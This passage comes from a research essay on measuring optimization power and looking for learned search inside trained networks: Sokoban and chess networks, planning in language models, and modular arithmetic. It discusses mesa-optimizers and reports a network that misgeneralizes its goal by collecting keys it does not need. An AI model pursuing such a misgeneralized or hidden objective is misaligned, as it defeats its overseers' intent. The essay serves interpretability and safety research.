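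Commenters also argued about computing time. One complained that the metric wasn't well defined, because an exhaustive search that runs for ten years can get a better score than the same search stopped after ten minutes. Another answered that a score belongs to a particular system, including its hardware and power supply, and that the problem arises only when scoring an algorithm in the abstract. Armstrong accepted a similar consequence elsewhere, that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant.

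The most damaging comment for claims about search compares subtraction with satisfiability. Subtraction means finding the y that makes x + y = z, given x and z. Satisfiability means finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true, and nobody knows how to do that quickly in every case. A random guess has a 1 in 2^20 chance of being right if y is a 20-digit binary number, and the same chance if the formula has 20 variables and a single solution. A pocket calculator and a powerful formula solver therefore both score 20 bits, even though the calculator uses a direct algorithm.

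### Later formulas

Several later proposals use utilities instead of a bare ranking. Below, p(y) is the default probability of outcome y, and u(y) is its utility.

In 2023, two researchers tried weighting each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one, u_min:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min) over outcomes y at least as good as x / Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min) over all y ]

With utilities from 0 to 7, the best outcome now scores 2 bits instead of 3, because it has 7 of the 28 units of total utility. But the formula is sensitive to the worst outcome's utility, even if that outcome has probability zero. Adding such an outcome with utility −1,000 raises the best outcome's score back to almost 3 bits.

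John Wentworth's approach converts the utilities into a probability distribution, q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y). If an action leads to outcomes with distribution p_a, its expected utility is

E[u] = log₂ Σ 2^u(y) − H(p_a, q)

where the cross-entropy H(p_a, q) is the average number of bits needed to describe the outcomes in a code designed for q. Raising expected utility is therefore the same as shortening that description. As a yardstick it has a drawback: multiplying all utilities by two changes nobody's preferences but doubles the difference in bits between any two actions.

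Scott Garrabrant suggested counting the smallest disturbance to the default that would have done as well:

OP = min D(p ‖ p′), over all distributions p′ with at least the expected utility achieved

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a good outcome has a 50% chance by default and the system raises it to 90%, the score is 0.74 bits. Any other disturbance the system causes on the way does not add to the score. The formula covers only improvements, so negative optimization needs a second term.

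The same two researchers wanted a continuous measure that does not depend on the scale or zero point of the utilities, equals zero when expected utility stays the same, rises whenever expected utility rises, and is an average over outcomes. They proved that any measure meeting all these conditions is expected utility with a particular choice of scale and zero point, which is why a better formula is hard to find. Garrabrant's proposal avoids this result because it is not an average over outcomes.

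All of these formulas compute a score from the default, the result and the preferences, so two systems that produce the same results get the same score, however different they are inside.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint proposed defining an optimizing system by how it behaves over time. Such a system tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way.

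One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05 and a first guess of 1, the estimates run 1, 1.2, 1.334. If someone then overwrites the estimate with 1.8, the next values are 1.354 and 1.399, which again approach 1.414. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer after such interference. Like the square-root program, a tree that loses a branch keeps growing toward its full size, and a building crew still finishes the house if someone moves its materials overnight. Billiard balls fail the test because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails because it stays in whatever new orbit a push puts it in.

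Flint's definition covers the whole physical system, including the thing that changes, so nobody has to say which part is the optimizer. It also requires more than one good outcome. A cart that ends in the best room once scores 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, but to qualify under Flint's definition, it would have to get there from many starting points and after being pushed off course.

The definition still depends on how the observer describes the system. One commenter pointed out that an observer can enlarge the basin of attraction at will by adding irrelevant variables that the system always resets to zero. A trivial timer that turns off ten switches every minute takes 1,024 configurations to a single one and corrects any switch that somebody flips. Another commenter raised the opposite problem. A program can minimize a function by solving symbolically for the point where its derivative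 is zero. This looks like optimization, but it has no series of improving estimates for anyone to disturb.

Flint counts a ball rolling into a valley as a weak optimizing system. The ball compares no candidates, so his definition does not distinguish search from other processes. According to *Defining optimization*, a page on research into agent foundations, there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". The page adds that even a good definition might not let anyone determine in practice whether a given system is one.

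### Bottle caps, tables and chess engines

Hubinger and colleagues' example of a non-optimizer, a bottle cap, comes from Daniel Filan, who credits Demski with the idea. Filan was arguing against definitions on which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved better with the system than without it, or than with the system scrambled. A bottle cap meets these definitions because it keeps water in the bottle. Suppose, as a crude baseline, that each water molecule would have an independent 50% chance of escaping from an open bottle. Half a liter of water contains more than 10^25 molecules, so a cap that keeps them all in has more than 10^25 bits of optimization power.

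Yudkowsky's rule about short descriptions excludes the bottle cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it well enough. Filan was uneasy with this reasoning, since a program can be an optimizer even if its source code makes its behavior easy to predict. He therefore added the example of his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. He would earn no money without it, but it would be odd to say that it is optimizing his bank balance. Flint's definition excludes the cap for a better reason, which is that the water just stays where it was, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

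In a chess position with 32 legal moves, finding the single best move is worth 5 bits if all moves have equal weight. A chess engine may find it by examining thousands of continuations. A table of best moves, which programmers have computed for endings with few pieces, gives the same move immediately and so scores the same 5 bits. Flint's criterion doesn't separate the engine from the table either, since a complete table of endings also recovers from any surprise move by looking up the new position. The engine searches during the game, whereas the table's search was done when it was computed. *Measuring Optimization Power* touches on this difference in timing with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose programmers wrote the program once, while the program itself has to optimize each game.

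This is why Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. Mixed cases are also common. According to *Optimisation*, every system guided by predictions arose from some selection process and often keeps traces of it, as a game-playing engine might combine search with stored openings.

The measure can also miss real search. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who described people who seem responsible for an act although they could not have done otherwise. A chess engine might have an identical backup that would step in if the first engine disappeared. Removing the first engine would not change the game, so relative to its absence it scores no bits, even though it is searching. A search can also fail because its model of the world is wrong. *Selection vs Control* notes that a search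 inside a controller can only do as well as its model allows, while the controller's success depends on what really happens, so an excellent search for routes on an outdated map may leave the cart in the worst room.

### Do effects matter more than mechanism?

One could reply that, for safety, only the effects matter. A harmful system is just as harmful if it found its actions in a table. Some alignment researchers made this case with a small network in a game where an agent earns reward for opening chests and needs a key for each. The network learns to head for the nearest key, which requires only a simple rule and no search. Where keys are plentiful, it keeps collecting keys it doesn't need. Its skills carry over to the new setting, but the goal an observer would ascribe to it is the wrong one.

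A risk assessment that looks only for search would miss this network, but the internals still matter. Filan wanted a definition someone could check from an algorithm's source code, because one purpose of identifying optimizers is to avoid running the dangerous ones. Effects can be measured only after they have occurred. Effects do matter for safety, but a high score cannot establish the conclusion of the generalization argument.

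Another difficulty is that the score can depend on who measures it. Demski noted that a search process contains its own possibilities and criterion, so one can compare its output with a random element of the same space. For a controller, an observer has to supply the alternatives, decide what an unoptimized controller would have done, and often guess the goal.

Demski later used one of Yudkowsky's examples to illustrate this problem. A friend drives a visitor to the airport, and the visitor can predict the arrival but not the turns. Arriving scores high against a baseline of random turns, but almost nothing against what the visitor actually expects. To get the high score, the visitor has to forget that the driver is heading for the airport while remembering everything else, which requires having already picked out the driver as an agent. Demski concluded that such a measure works better for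 checking agents one has already located than for locating them. For a trained network, a large number of bits may reflect the observer's baseline more than any candidates inside it.

### Behavior that says more than a score

Some behavioral experiments are more informative because they vary a condition, such as thinking time, and measure how performance changes. A lookup table gives the same answer after a second as after an hour. A process that draws candidates at random and keeps the best one gains about one bit of optimization power each time the number of draws doubles. If a system improves with extra time, as a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban did, it is doing more than retrieving a stored answer.

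But improvement shows only that the system uses the extra steps. Gradient descent gets closer to the square root of 2 with every step while holding a single estimate. The maze algorithm that closes dead ends also improves with more time. On the nine-room maze, it leaves some wrong turns open after its first round and none after the second. A flat result doesn't rule out search either. A network that makes one forward pass per move has a fixed number of steps, and any search inside it must finish within them whether the position is easy or hard.

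A second experiment changes the goal. After a system has reliably steered the cart to the leftmost room, the experimenters pick a new best room at random and tell the system which one it is. A system that keeps turning left will average about 1.4 bits, no better than chance. One that stays near 10 bits takes the goal as an input. That rules out a policy tuned to a single room, but not a large table or a direct algorithm, since those can accept new goals too. A system that fails may still search, but for a goal that is fixed inside it. For example, a chess engine built to win will still search for winning moves when told to lose.

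The size of the change needed to redirect a system can indicate how it stores its goal. Flint noted that altering a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a new place, whereas giving a tree differently shaped leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells. If a tiny change redirects a system and leaves its competence intact, the system probably stores its goal in one place. This supports the claim that the system has an explicit objective, which is part of what Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer, but it gives little evidence about whether the system compares candidates.

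Disturbances can also distinguish between systems with the same score, especially if they require a detour. A ball rolling down a valley recovers from a push, but it stops at a barrier. Flint expects that an intelligent robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. The robot would have to move the ball up before it could go down, which no rule like "always reduce the distance" would produce. But a robot that had practiced on many barriers could have learned a rule for lifting balls over them, so the experiment is most informative when the robot's learned rules do not cover the obstacle.

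## Looking for search inside a network

Behavioral experiments often cannot distinguish a search from a direct algorithm that gives the same answers, so researchers also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally during a run. They can look separately for each part of candidate search: several candidates, a rating of each, and a choice based on the ratings. The choice must also determine the output, because a search can't explain the network's answers if the rest of the network overrides its result.

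### Four tools

Suppose a network receives a picture of the nine-room maze, with the start in room 4 and the exit in room 9, and correctly outputs "south" as the first step.

```
1 - 2 - 3
|
4 - 5 - 6
|
7 - 8 - 9
```

A researcher who suspects that the network works out the whole route 4-7-8-9 before it answers can use four tools to check.

A probe is a small model that the researcher trains to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the route will pass through room 8. If the probe is right about mazes it did not see in training, the activations must contain that information in some form. But they also contain a copy of the maze, and a capable probe could solve the maze on its own. To check, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights and compare its accuracy. Even if the probe does much worse there, the trained network may hold the information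 without using it.

Ablation removes part of the computation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. If deleting the activations for room 8 changes the network's answer to "east", the network needed something stored there. However, damage to almost any heavily used part of a network lowers its performance, so the result means little without a comparison to similar damage elsewhere. Ablation can also miss a part that matters if another part takes over, as the backup chess engine did in Filan's example.

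Activation patching replaces some activations with those from a different run. The researcher changes the maze by walling up the door between rooms 8 and 9 and opening one between 6 and 9, so that the correct first step becomes east. The researcher runs the network on the changed maze, then runs it on the original maze while overwriting the activations for room 8 with those from the first run. If the answer switches to "east", the choice depended on information in those activations. The result is only informative if the two mazes are nearly alike, since otherwise activations would differ everywhere. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, points out that patching one part at a time also misses effects that spread over many parts.

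Steering adds a pattern to the activations to produce a particular behavior. If a probe associates some pattern with routes through room 5, the researcher can add that pattern and see whether the network now steps east. If it does, that is more convincing than a drop in performance, because the researcher predicted one specific new answer. The change has to be small, though. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that adding a fixed multiple of a probe's pattern made their agent act at random, so they instead calculated the smallest change that would raise the probe's reading to a chosen level.

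None of these tools detects search by itself. Even perfect evidence that the network computes the route 4-7-8-9 in advance would not establish search, because a direct algorithm also produces one route. The researcher would also have to find traces of a rejected route, such as 4-5-6, and of whatever caused the network to reject it.

### Sokoban: routes that compete

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). "Model-free" means that the researchers gave the network no model of the game's rules and no built-in planner. They argued from its behavior that it plans anyway, partly using a version of the generalization argument. They reasoned that a simple learned function would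 struggle to make accurate predictions across an enormous number of layouts, whereas a planning algorithm can work out its predictions for the layout at hand.

The network is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. For each move, it runs a stack of three layers three times. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy in 2024 on 900,000 levels, each with a 10 by 10 grid and four boxes. When they gave it six extra steps of computation before its first move, it solved an additional 4.7% of levels.

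The agent had also learned to give itself extra computation time. It sometimes walked in a circle, mostly near the start of a level, although every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. When the researchers inserted as many extra computation steps just before a circle as the circle would have taken, the agent usually skipped it. In at least 60% of cases, its next 30 or more moves were then the same as those it would have made after the circle. This suggests that the agent used the circles for computation. However, the extra time a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions that an A* search had to examine there.

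Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of actions an agent intends to take, from search, which they defined as search among candidate plans. They had good evidence for a plan. Their probes could predict from the activations which way the boxes would later move, and steering with these probes changed a box's direction in 44% of attempts. But when they looked inside the network, they found "very little evidence in favor of *search*". They did not find two plans present at the same time, or anything that would decide between plans. They still thought the behavior strongly suggested search, but could not rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute.

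Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the network's weights as well as its activations and found competing routes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the level. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square represents a future move from that square. For example, a high number on a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down.

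The left drawing below shows part of an open room with a box (B) and a target (T). The other two show equally good routes.

```
B . .      ↓ . .      → → ↓
. . .      ↓ . .      . . ↓
. . T      → → T      . . T
```

The network can hold both routes at once, because "down" and "right" have separate channels. It builds routes and chooses between them in four steps, which overlap in time:

1. It places short pieces of route beside the boxes and the targets.
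2. It extends these pieces square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than the weights for turning, so a route mostly turns when it can't continue. Negative signals at walls and targets stop it from going too far.
3. It prunes routes that fail. A wall puts a negative number at the blocked end, and the weights that extend routes also pass this number back along the route, which weakens all of it.
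4. On each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until the strongest one remains.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one was slightly stronger and soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This is the evidence for competition that was missing in 2024.

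The researchers tested pruning in a 20 by 20 level where the network first extended a route into a dead end. A negative signal then spread back from the wall, the route weakened, and an alternative from an earlier junction replaced it. When the researchers forced the signal at the wall to be positive, the route continued straight through the wall. They repeated this intervention at many points in 512 levels. It prevented the neighboring part of the route from weakening in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 49% in the channels for the next few moves. They suggest that the second figure is lower because negative signals have other uses in those channels, including the competition between directions.

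The researchers ran an ablation to test how much the network relies on these channels. They erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves, leaving only what the network could compute afresh from one picture of the level. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37. To compare groups of equal size, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter much more than an equal number of the others, though the others also contribute.

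The winning route determines what the agent does. When the researchers edited the channels for box movements, the agent switched to an action they had chosen in 86% of trials. Other channels extract the next step from the plan, and editing those worked in about 99% of trials.

The researchers' account of the mechanism also explained a failure. The network's final stage only accepts 10 by 10 grids, so for larger levels they replaced it with a probe that reads the next move from the activations. The network still failed on a 40 by 40 level, because the activations faded as a route grew and could not extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, the activations no longer faded and the network solved the level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer backtrack. If the network had only stored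 answers to small levels, scaling up a few weights would be unlikely to make it solve large ones, though it still might if the network used a direct algorithm such as closing dead ends.

Four more networks with different random starting weights developed the same kinds of channels and connections, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. The explanation is still incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels and do not know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Sometimes moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle changed the network's plan for no apparent reason.

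There is thus good evidence for two of the four parts of candidate search: the network represents several partial routes, and the surviving route controls the agent. The choice between routes is also visible in the weights. Evaluation is the least conventional part, because no separate component of the network rates a finished plan. A route's strength is its rating, and it depends on how well the route extends, whether it meets an obstacle and how it fares against neighboring routes. Some of the unexplained channels also strengthen or weaken routes, and much of their effect may well come from heuristics.

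### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have settled whether a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent can exist. They present a network that they say is one, citing its planning process and its learned value function.

A standard value function gives each state a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come. The Sokoban network instead spreads a route's value over the route's squares, and this value flows along the route in both directions until it settles. Each layer has its own version of the value, and the network treats each box separately.

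The values in the path channels also differ from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 points per step and so favored short solutions. They do not reflect a route's length. To show this, the researchers set up a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and placed both in the network's memory with two squares missing from each. The network kept the longer route because it reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network kept the shorter one.

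In ordinary play, short routes usually win because they connect first. This preference comes from how routes grow, so it would not be apparent from the values alone. The mismatch is harmless here, but it shows that even in a small network (about 1.3 million weights), finding a value function does not reveal everything the system tends to pursue.

Whether the network fits the definition from Hubinger and colleagues depends on what counts as an explicitly represented objective. The network represents where the targets are and favors routes that reach them. But the same activations serve as both the plan and its score, and Taufeeque and colleagues did not find a separate objective that one could replace while leaving the planner alone. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues list "sort of a value function" among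 the findings and call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The evidence that the network searches through partial plans is stronger than the evidence that it has an explicitly represented objective in the strict sense of a separate, replaceable one.

*Interpreting learned search* appeared in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, under a more cautious title, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels: a Mechanistic Description of Planning in a Sokoban RNN*. Its abstract describes how the network stores and constructs plans, and says that the weights represent part of a model of how actions change the game. "Planning" is a weaker claim than "search" under the 2024 definitions, because a system can have a plan without comparing it to another. But the new title is not a retraction, since the slides define search as considering many plans and picking the best,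 and keep the word "mesa-optimizer".

### Chess: looking ahead in one forward pass

The Sokoban network can work on a plan over many moves. A chess policy network is a harder test because it has only one forward pass for each move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of a network similar to AlphaZero's policy network, which earlier discussions had approached through definitions and guesswork. The network they studied comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on neural networks. Without the engine's tree search, it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

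"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles drawn from a set of 900,000, each with a single winning move. The researchers kept the puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version does not, since these were the positions where they most expected it to look ahead. They numbered both players' moves in one sequence, so the third move is the one the player makes after the opponent's reply.

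The network has separate activations for each square of the board, so Jenner and colleagues could look for future moves on the squares where pieces would land. They patched in activations from a slightly altered position that changed Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. Patching the landing square of the third move reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, patching the most sensitive other square had a much smaller effect.

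A second experiment tested an attention head, a component that moves information between squares. This head often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing this one connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect that would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and it found the landing square only 15% of the time.

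They call this look-ahead and not search because they followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test for "what one might call *search*", in which Leela would compare several lines. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview for Filan's podcast. The network might recognize a checkmate that would be good to play later and prepare for it, or it might consider several moves and evaluate each by its follow-ups. The experiments did not distinguish between the two. Jenner added that with the probe alone, he would have been "pretty worried" about any claim about the mechanism.

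He also described an informal test on a few puzzles with two ways to begin a checkmate. When the researchers interfered with one of the two ways, the network still evaluated the position as winning. Interfering with both lowered the evaluation sharply. This would fit a network that checks whether at least one of the two lines works, but the researchers never turned the test into a proper experiment.

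Cruz tested the comparison between lines more systematically, using 609 puzzles. In the main analysis, Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of one first move raised the odds of the other, as expected, because the two compete for the same output. More importantly, patching the third move of one line often raised the odds of the first move of the other. Later moves in one line therefore seem to affect whether the network chooses the other.

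Cruz found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, although probes could decode that move only poorly. The attention head from the earlier study also carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves when the landing squares followed a familiar pattern. It had a larger role in positions that led to checkmate, while another head mattered more in the rest. Cruz thought the repeated patterns suggested a general mechanism, but could not tell whether it was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

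The evidence that Leela represents two lines is better than the evidence that it evaluates them by working out what the opponent would do, which one would expect to be a large part of a chess search. Patching the square of the opponent's reply had little direct effect unless it was also the square of one of the player's own moves. Probes can read information about these replies, so the network may use it in a way that patching misses. Jenner and colleagues suggested that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

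### Solutions found and then overridden

Even if Leela's look-ahead is a search, it does not necessarily decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) showed this in the same network using the logit lens, which applies the network's output stage to the activations of an earlier layer to show which move the network would play if it stopped there.

In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the network's final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. Using selection criteria like those of the earlier study, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The winning line ended in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those were mates in two.

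The look-ahead was still working in these positions. Patching the landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, the same attention head was important, and probes could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chose.

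The network tended to replace bold moves with safe ones. A sacrifice was part of the solution in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, but the network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of them. The researchers found that early and middle layers favored threats against the opponent, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and limiting the opponent's threats.

To test whether this caused the errors, they steered the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats when choosing a move. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones. Overall, the network newly solved 519 puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

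The steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it. Part of its success must therefore come from making the network favor bold moves in puzzles where bold moves usually work, and not only from recovering solutions the network had already found. The look-ahead connection also did not explain every case. In forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the correct move first, cutting the connection removed that move from first place 29.9% of the time. In the rest, other connections or ordinary heuristics may have kept it there.

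The network was not directly trained to make these mistakes. Leela's policy network learns to match the moves that a tree search examines most often. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. They think such positions probably never occurred in training, and that the network applied a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games. The late layers are still useful overall. In a tournament between layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the second-to-last layer 1670.

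Leela does not play the mate in two in roughly 2,000 of these positions, so finding look-ahead in the network does not imply that it will always play one. Nor does a wrong move show that the network failed to find the right one. A correct move isn't proof of look-ahead either. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles in the selected set showed no effect, and guessed that look-ahead is always present to some extent but that heuristics often determine the move without it.

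A network can contain a search and solve new puzzles without the search contributing to the solutions, so the generalization argument requires an experiment on those same puzzles that connects the search to the network's success. The results also complicate Wentworth's proposal to aim a network's search at a better goal. In a network like Leela's, the redirected search could find the right plan, but late layers biased toward other moves could still override it.

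### Planned words in language models

A language model could use the forward pass for one token (a word or piece of a word) to prepare for one it will write much later. Researchers at Anthropic reported a case of this in 2025. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, describe the finding and use it to develop a general test.

Researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before writing any of the next, the model had active representations of "rabbit" and "habit". It normally wrote a line ending in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the representation of that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

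The test by Nainani and colleagues uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features which, ideally, each have a recognizable meaning. For a feature to count as evidence of planning, it has to pass two requirements:

- It encodes a future token. If one applies the model's output stage to the feature, that token is among those it promotes most.
- It influences the path to that token. Suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one of the tokens in between, and the future token disappears from the text.

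A feature that encodes a future token but has an effect only immediately before the model writes that token counts as improvisation. Requiring an earlier effect keeps the test from relying only on evidence that the feature encodes the token, which is the kind of evidence a probe gives.

Nainani and colleagues applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, using the same opening line. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but nothing in the model met both requirements. Features for "habit" became important only at the last word. Both models completed the same rhyme, one by preparing the word in advance and the other apparently without doing so, and a reader could not tell from the poems alone which model had planned.

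They also examined 60 short programming tasks that Gemma had solved. The test could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to write a function for tetrahedral numbers, the numbers of balls in triangular pyramids, using the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Just before the model wrote the first bracket, a feature was already promoting the "2" that comes later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model instead tried to compute each number from the previous one, which gave wrong results.

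The other 36 tasks are not evidence that Gemma worked without a plan. The researchers excluded cases where the future token already appeared in the prompt or where steering made the output nonsensical. The test also checks for particular tokens, so it could miss a more abstract plan, such as an intention to use a loop without any specific wording.

Planning in this sense requires much less than candidate search. A model can pass the test by representing one future token and no alternative, which in Sourbut's terms would be a reaction. The rhyme in Claude comes closer to search, since two possible endings were active and suppressing one led to the other. That is good evidence that the model represented several candidates and that they affected its output, but not that it evaluated them. The experiment did not reveal why the model normally produced "rabbit", and the reason could simply be that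 the word has a stronger association with carrots.

Gemma's base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, also promoted competing candidates. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, it promoted both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. It wrote the wrong formula, but wrote the correct one when Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for the minus sign. The instruction-trained version promoted only the "2" there. The base version solved all 11 tasks in which the instruction-trained version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which that version had planned. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training improves the choice of plans and does not create planning from nothing.

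## Ruling out direct algorithms and collections of heuristics

A network can solve problems it never saw in training without using search. It can instead run a direct algorithm, apply a collection of heuristics, or compute a function that imitates the results of another program's search. Researchers have studied networks of each kind.

### Arithmetic on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. This means the numbers start again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers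 call this delayed generalization "grokking".

By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method, which resembles adding by turning the hands of a clock:

1. The network places each number on five circles. On one of them, every step from a number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn. After dropping whole turns, 100 lies at 44/113 of a turn and 20 at 54/113. On the other circles the steps are 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts of 113. The network represents the positions by their sines and cosines.
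2. It adds the two angles with the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines. On the circle above, the sum lies at 98/113.
3. For each possible answer from 0 to 112, it calculates the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 if they coincide, as they do for 7, which also lies at 98/113.
4. It adds up the cosines from the five circles and outputs the answer with the highest total.

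A single circle would not be reliable. On the one above, 15 lies next to 7 and gets a cosine of 0.998, but the two numbers are far apart on some of the other circles. If all five circles had equal weight, 7 would get a total of 5 and 15 would get about 1.4.

The researchers confirmed this account with ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with formulas had no effect on accuracy.

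The network has already computed the sum, as an angle, before the last two steps. In those steps it scores 113 answers and picks the best, which may resemble candidate search but only converts the angle back into a number. The 113 answers also do not count as candidates, because the list is fixed in advance.

The network also held a lookup table and an algorithm at the same time, so a network can both memorize and generalize. The algorithm formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Weight decay, a training rule that favors small weights, then removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

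*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends this work to multiplication. It reports that a transformer learned to multiply modulo a prime by turning multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents and gets 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier analyses had found no such method because they broke the weights down into waves that suit addition, and the structure became simple only with waves that suit multiplication. Failing to find a direct algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a network has none.

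An explanation of one network may not hold for another trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a finding that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. Even when the mechanism is the same, the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts, as *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows.

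### Spreading through a graph

Some networks use a parallel computation that is harder to classify. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave small transformers a list of one-way connections between numbered nodes, a start and a goal. The transformers had to name the next node on a path to the goal. The graphs had up to 41 nodes and no loops, and the researchers kept all test examples out of the training data. They measured difficulty by lookahead, which is roughly how many steps ahead one must look to tell the right path from the wrong ones.

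Success depended on the training examples. A network trained on randomly generated graphs, most of which need a lookahead of only one or two, was right 93% of the time at a lookahead of four but only 26% at five. Another network, trained on an even mix of lookaheads in graphs designed so that simple heuristics would not work, was right at least 96% of the time at every lookahead up to 20.

Saparov and colleagues found that this network stores, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer can expand a node's set by adding the set of a node at the outer edge of the first set. The table shows this process at its most efficient for a line of eight nodes, where 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3, and so on.

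| | Set for node 1 | Set for node 3 | Set for node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **After layer 1** | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| **After layer 2** | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| **After layer 3** | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–8 |
| **After layer 4** | 1–8 | 3–8 | 5–8 |

For example, node 1's set extends to node 3 before layer 3. Layer 3 adds node 3's set to it, so it then extends to node 5. From layer 2 on, each layer can double the distance the set covers, from one step to two, four and eight. Four layers are therefore enough to establish that node 1 can reach node 8, seven steps away.

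The researchers reconstructed the computation for 2,000 examples. They found this method in at least 92% of examples in every group they tested, but in no more than 5% when they analyzed an untrained network. The trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have, because it had more layers than it needed. This explains why the accuracy of a network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 fell to 53% at 17, though it still handled lookaheads of 13 and 14.

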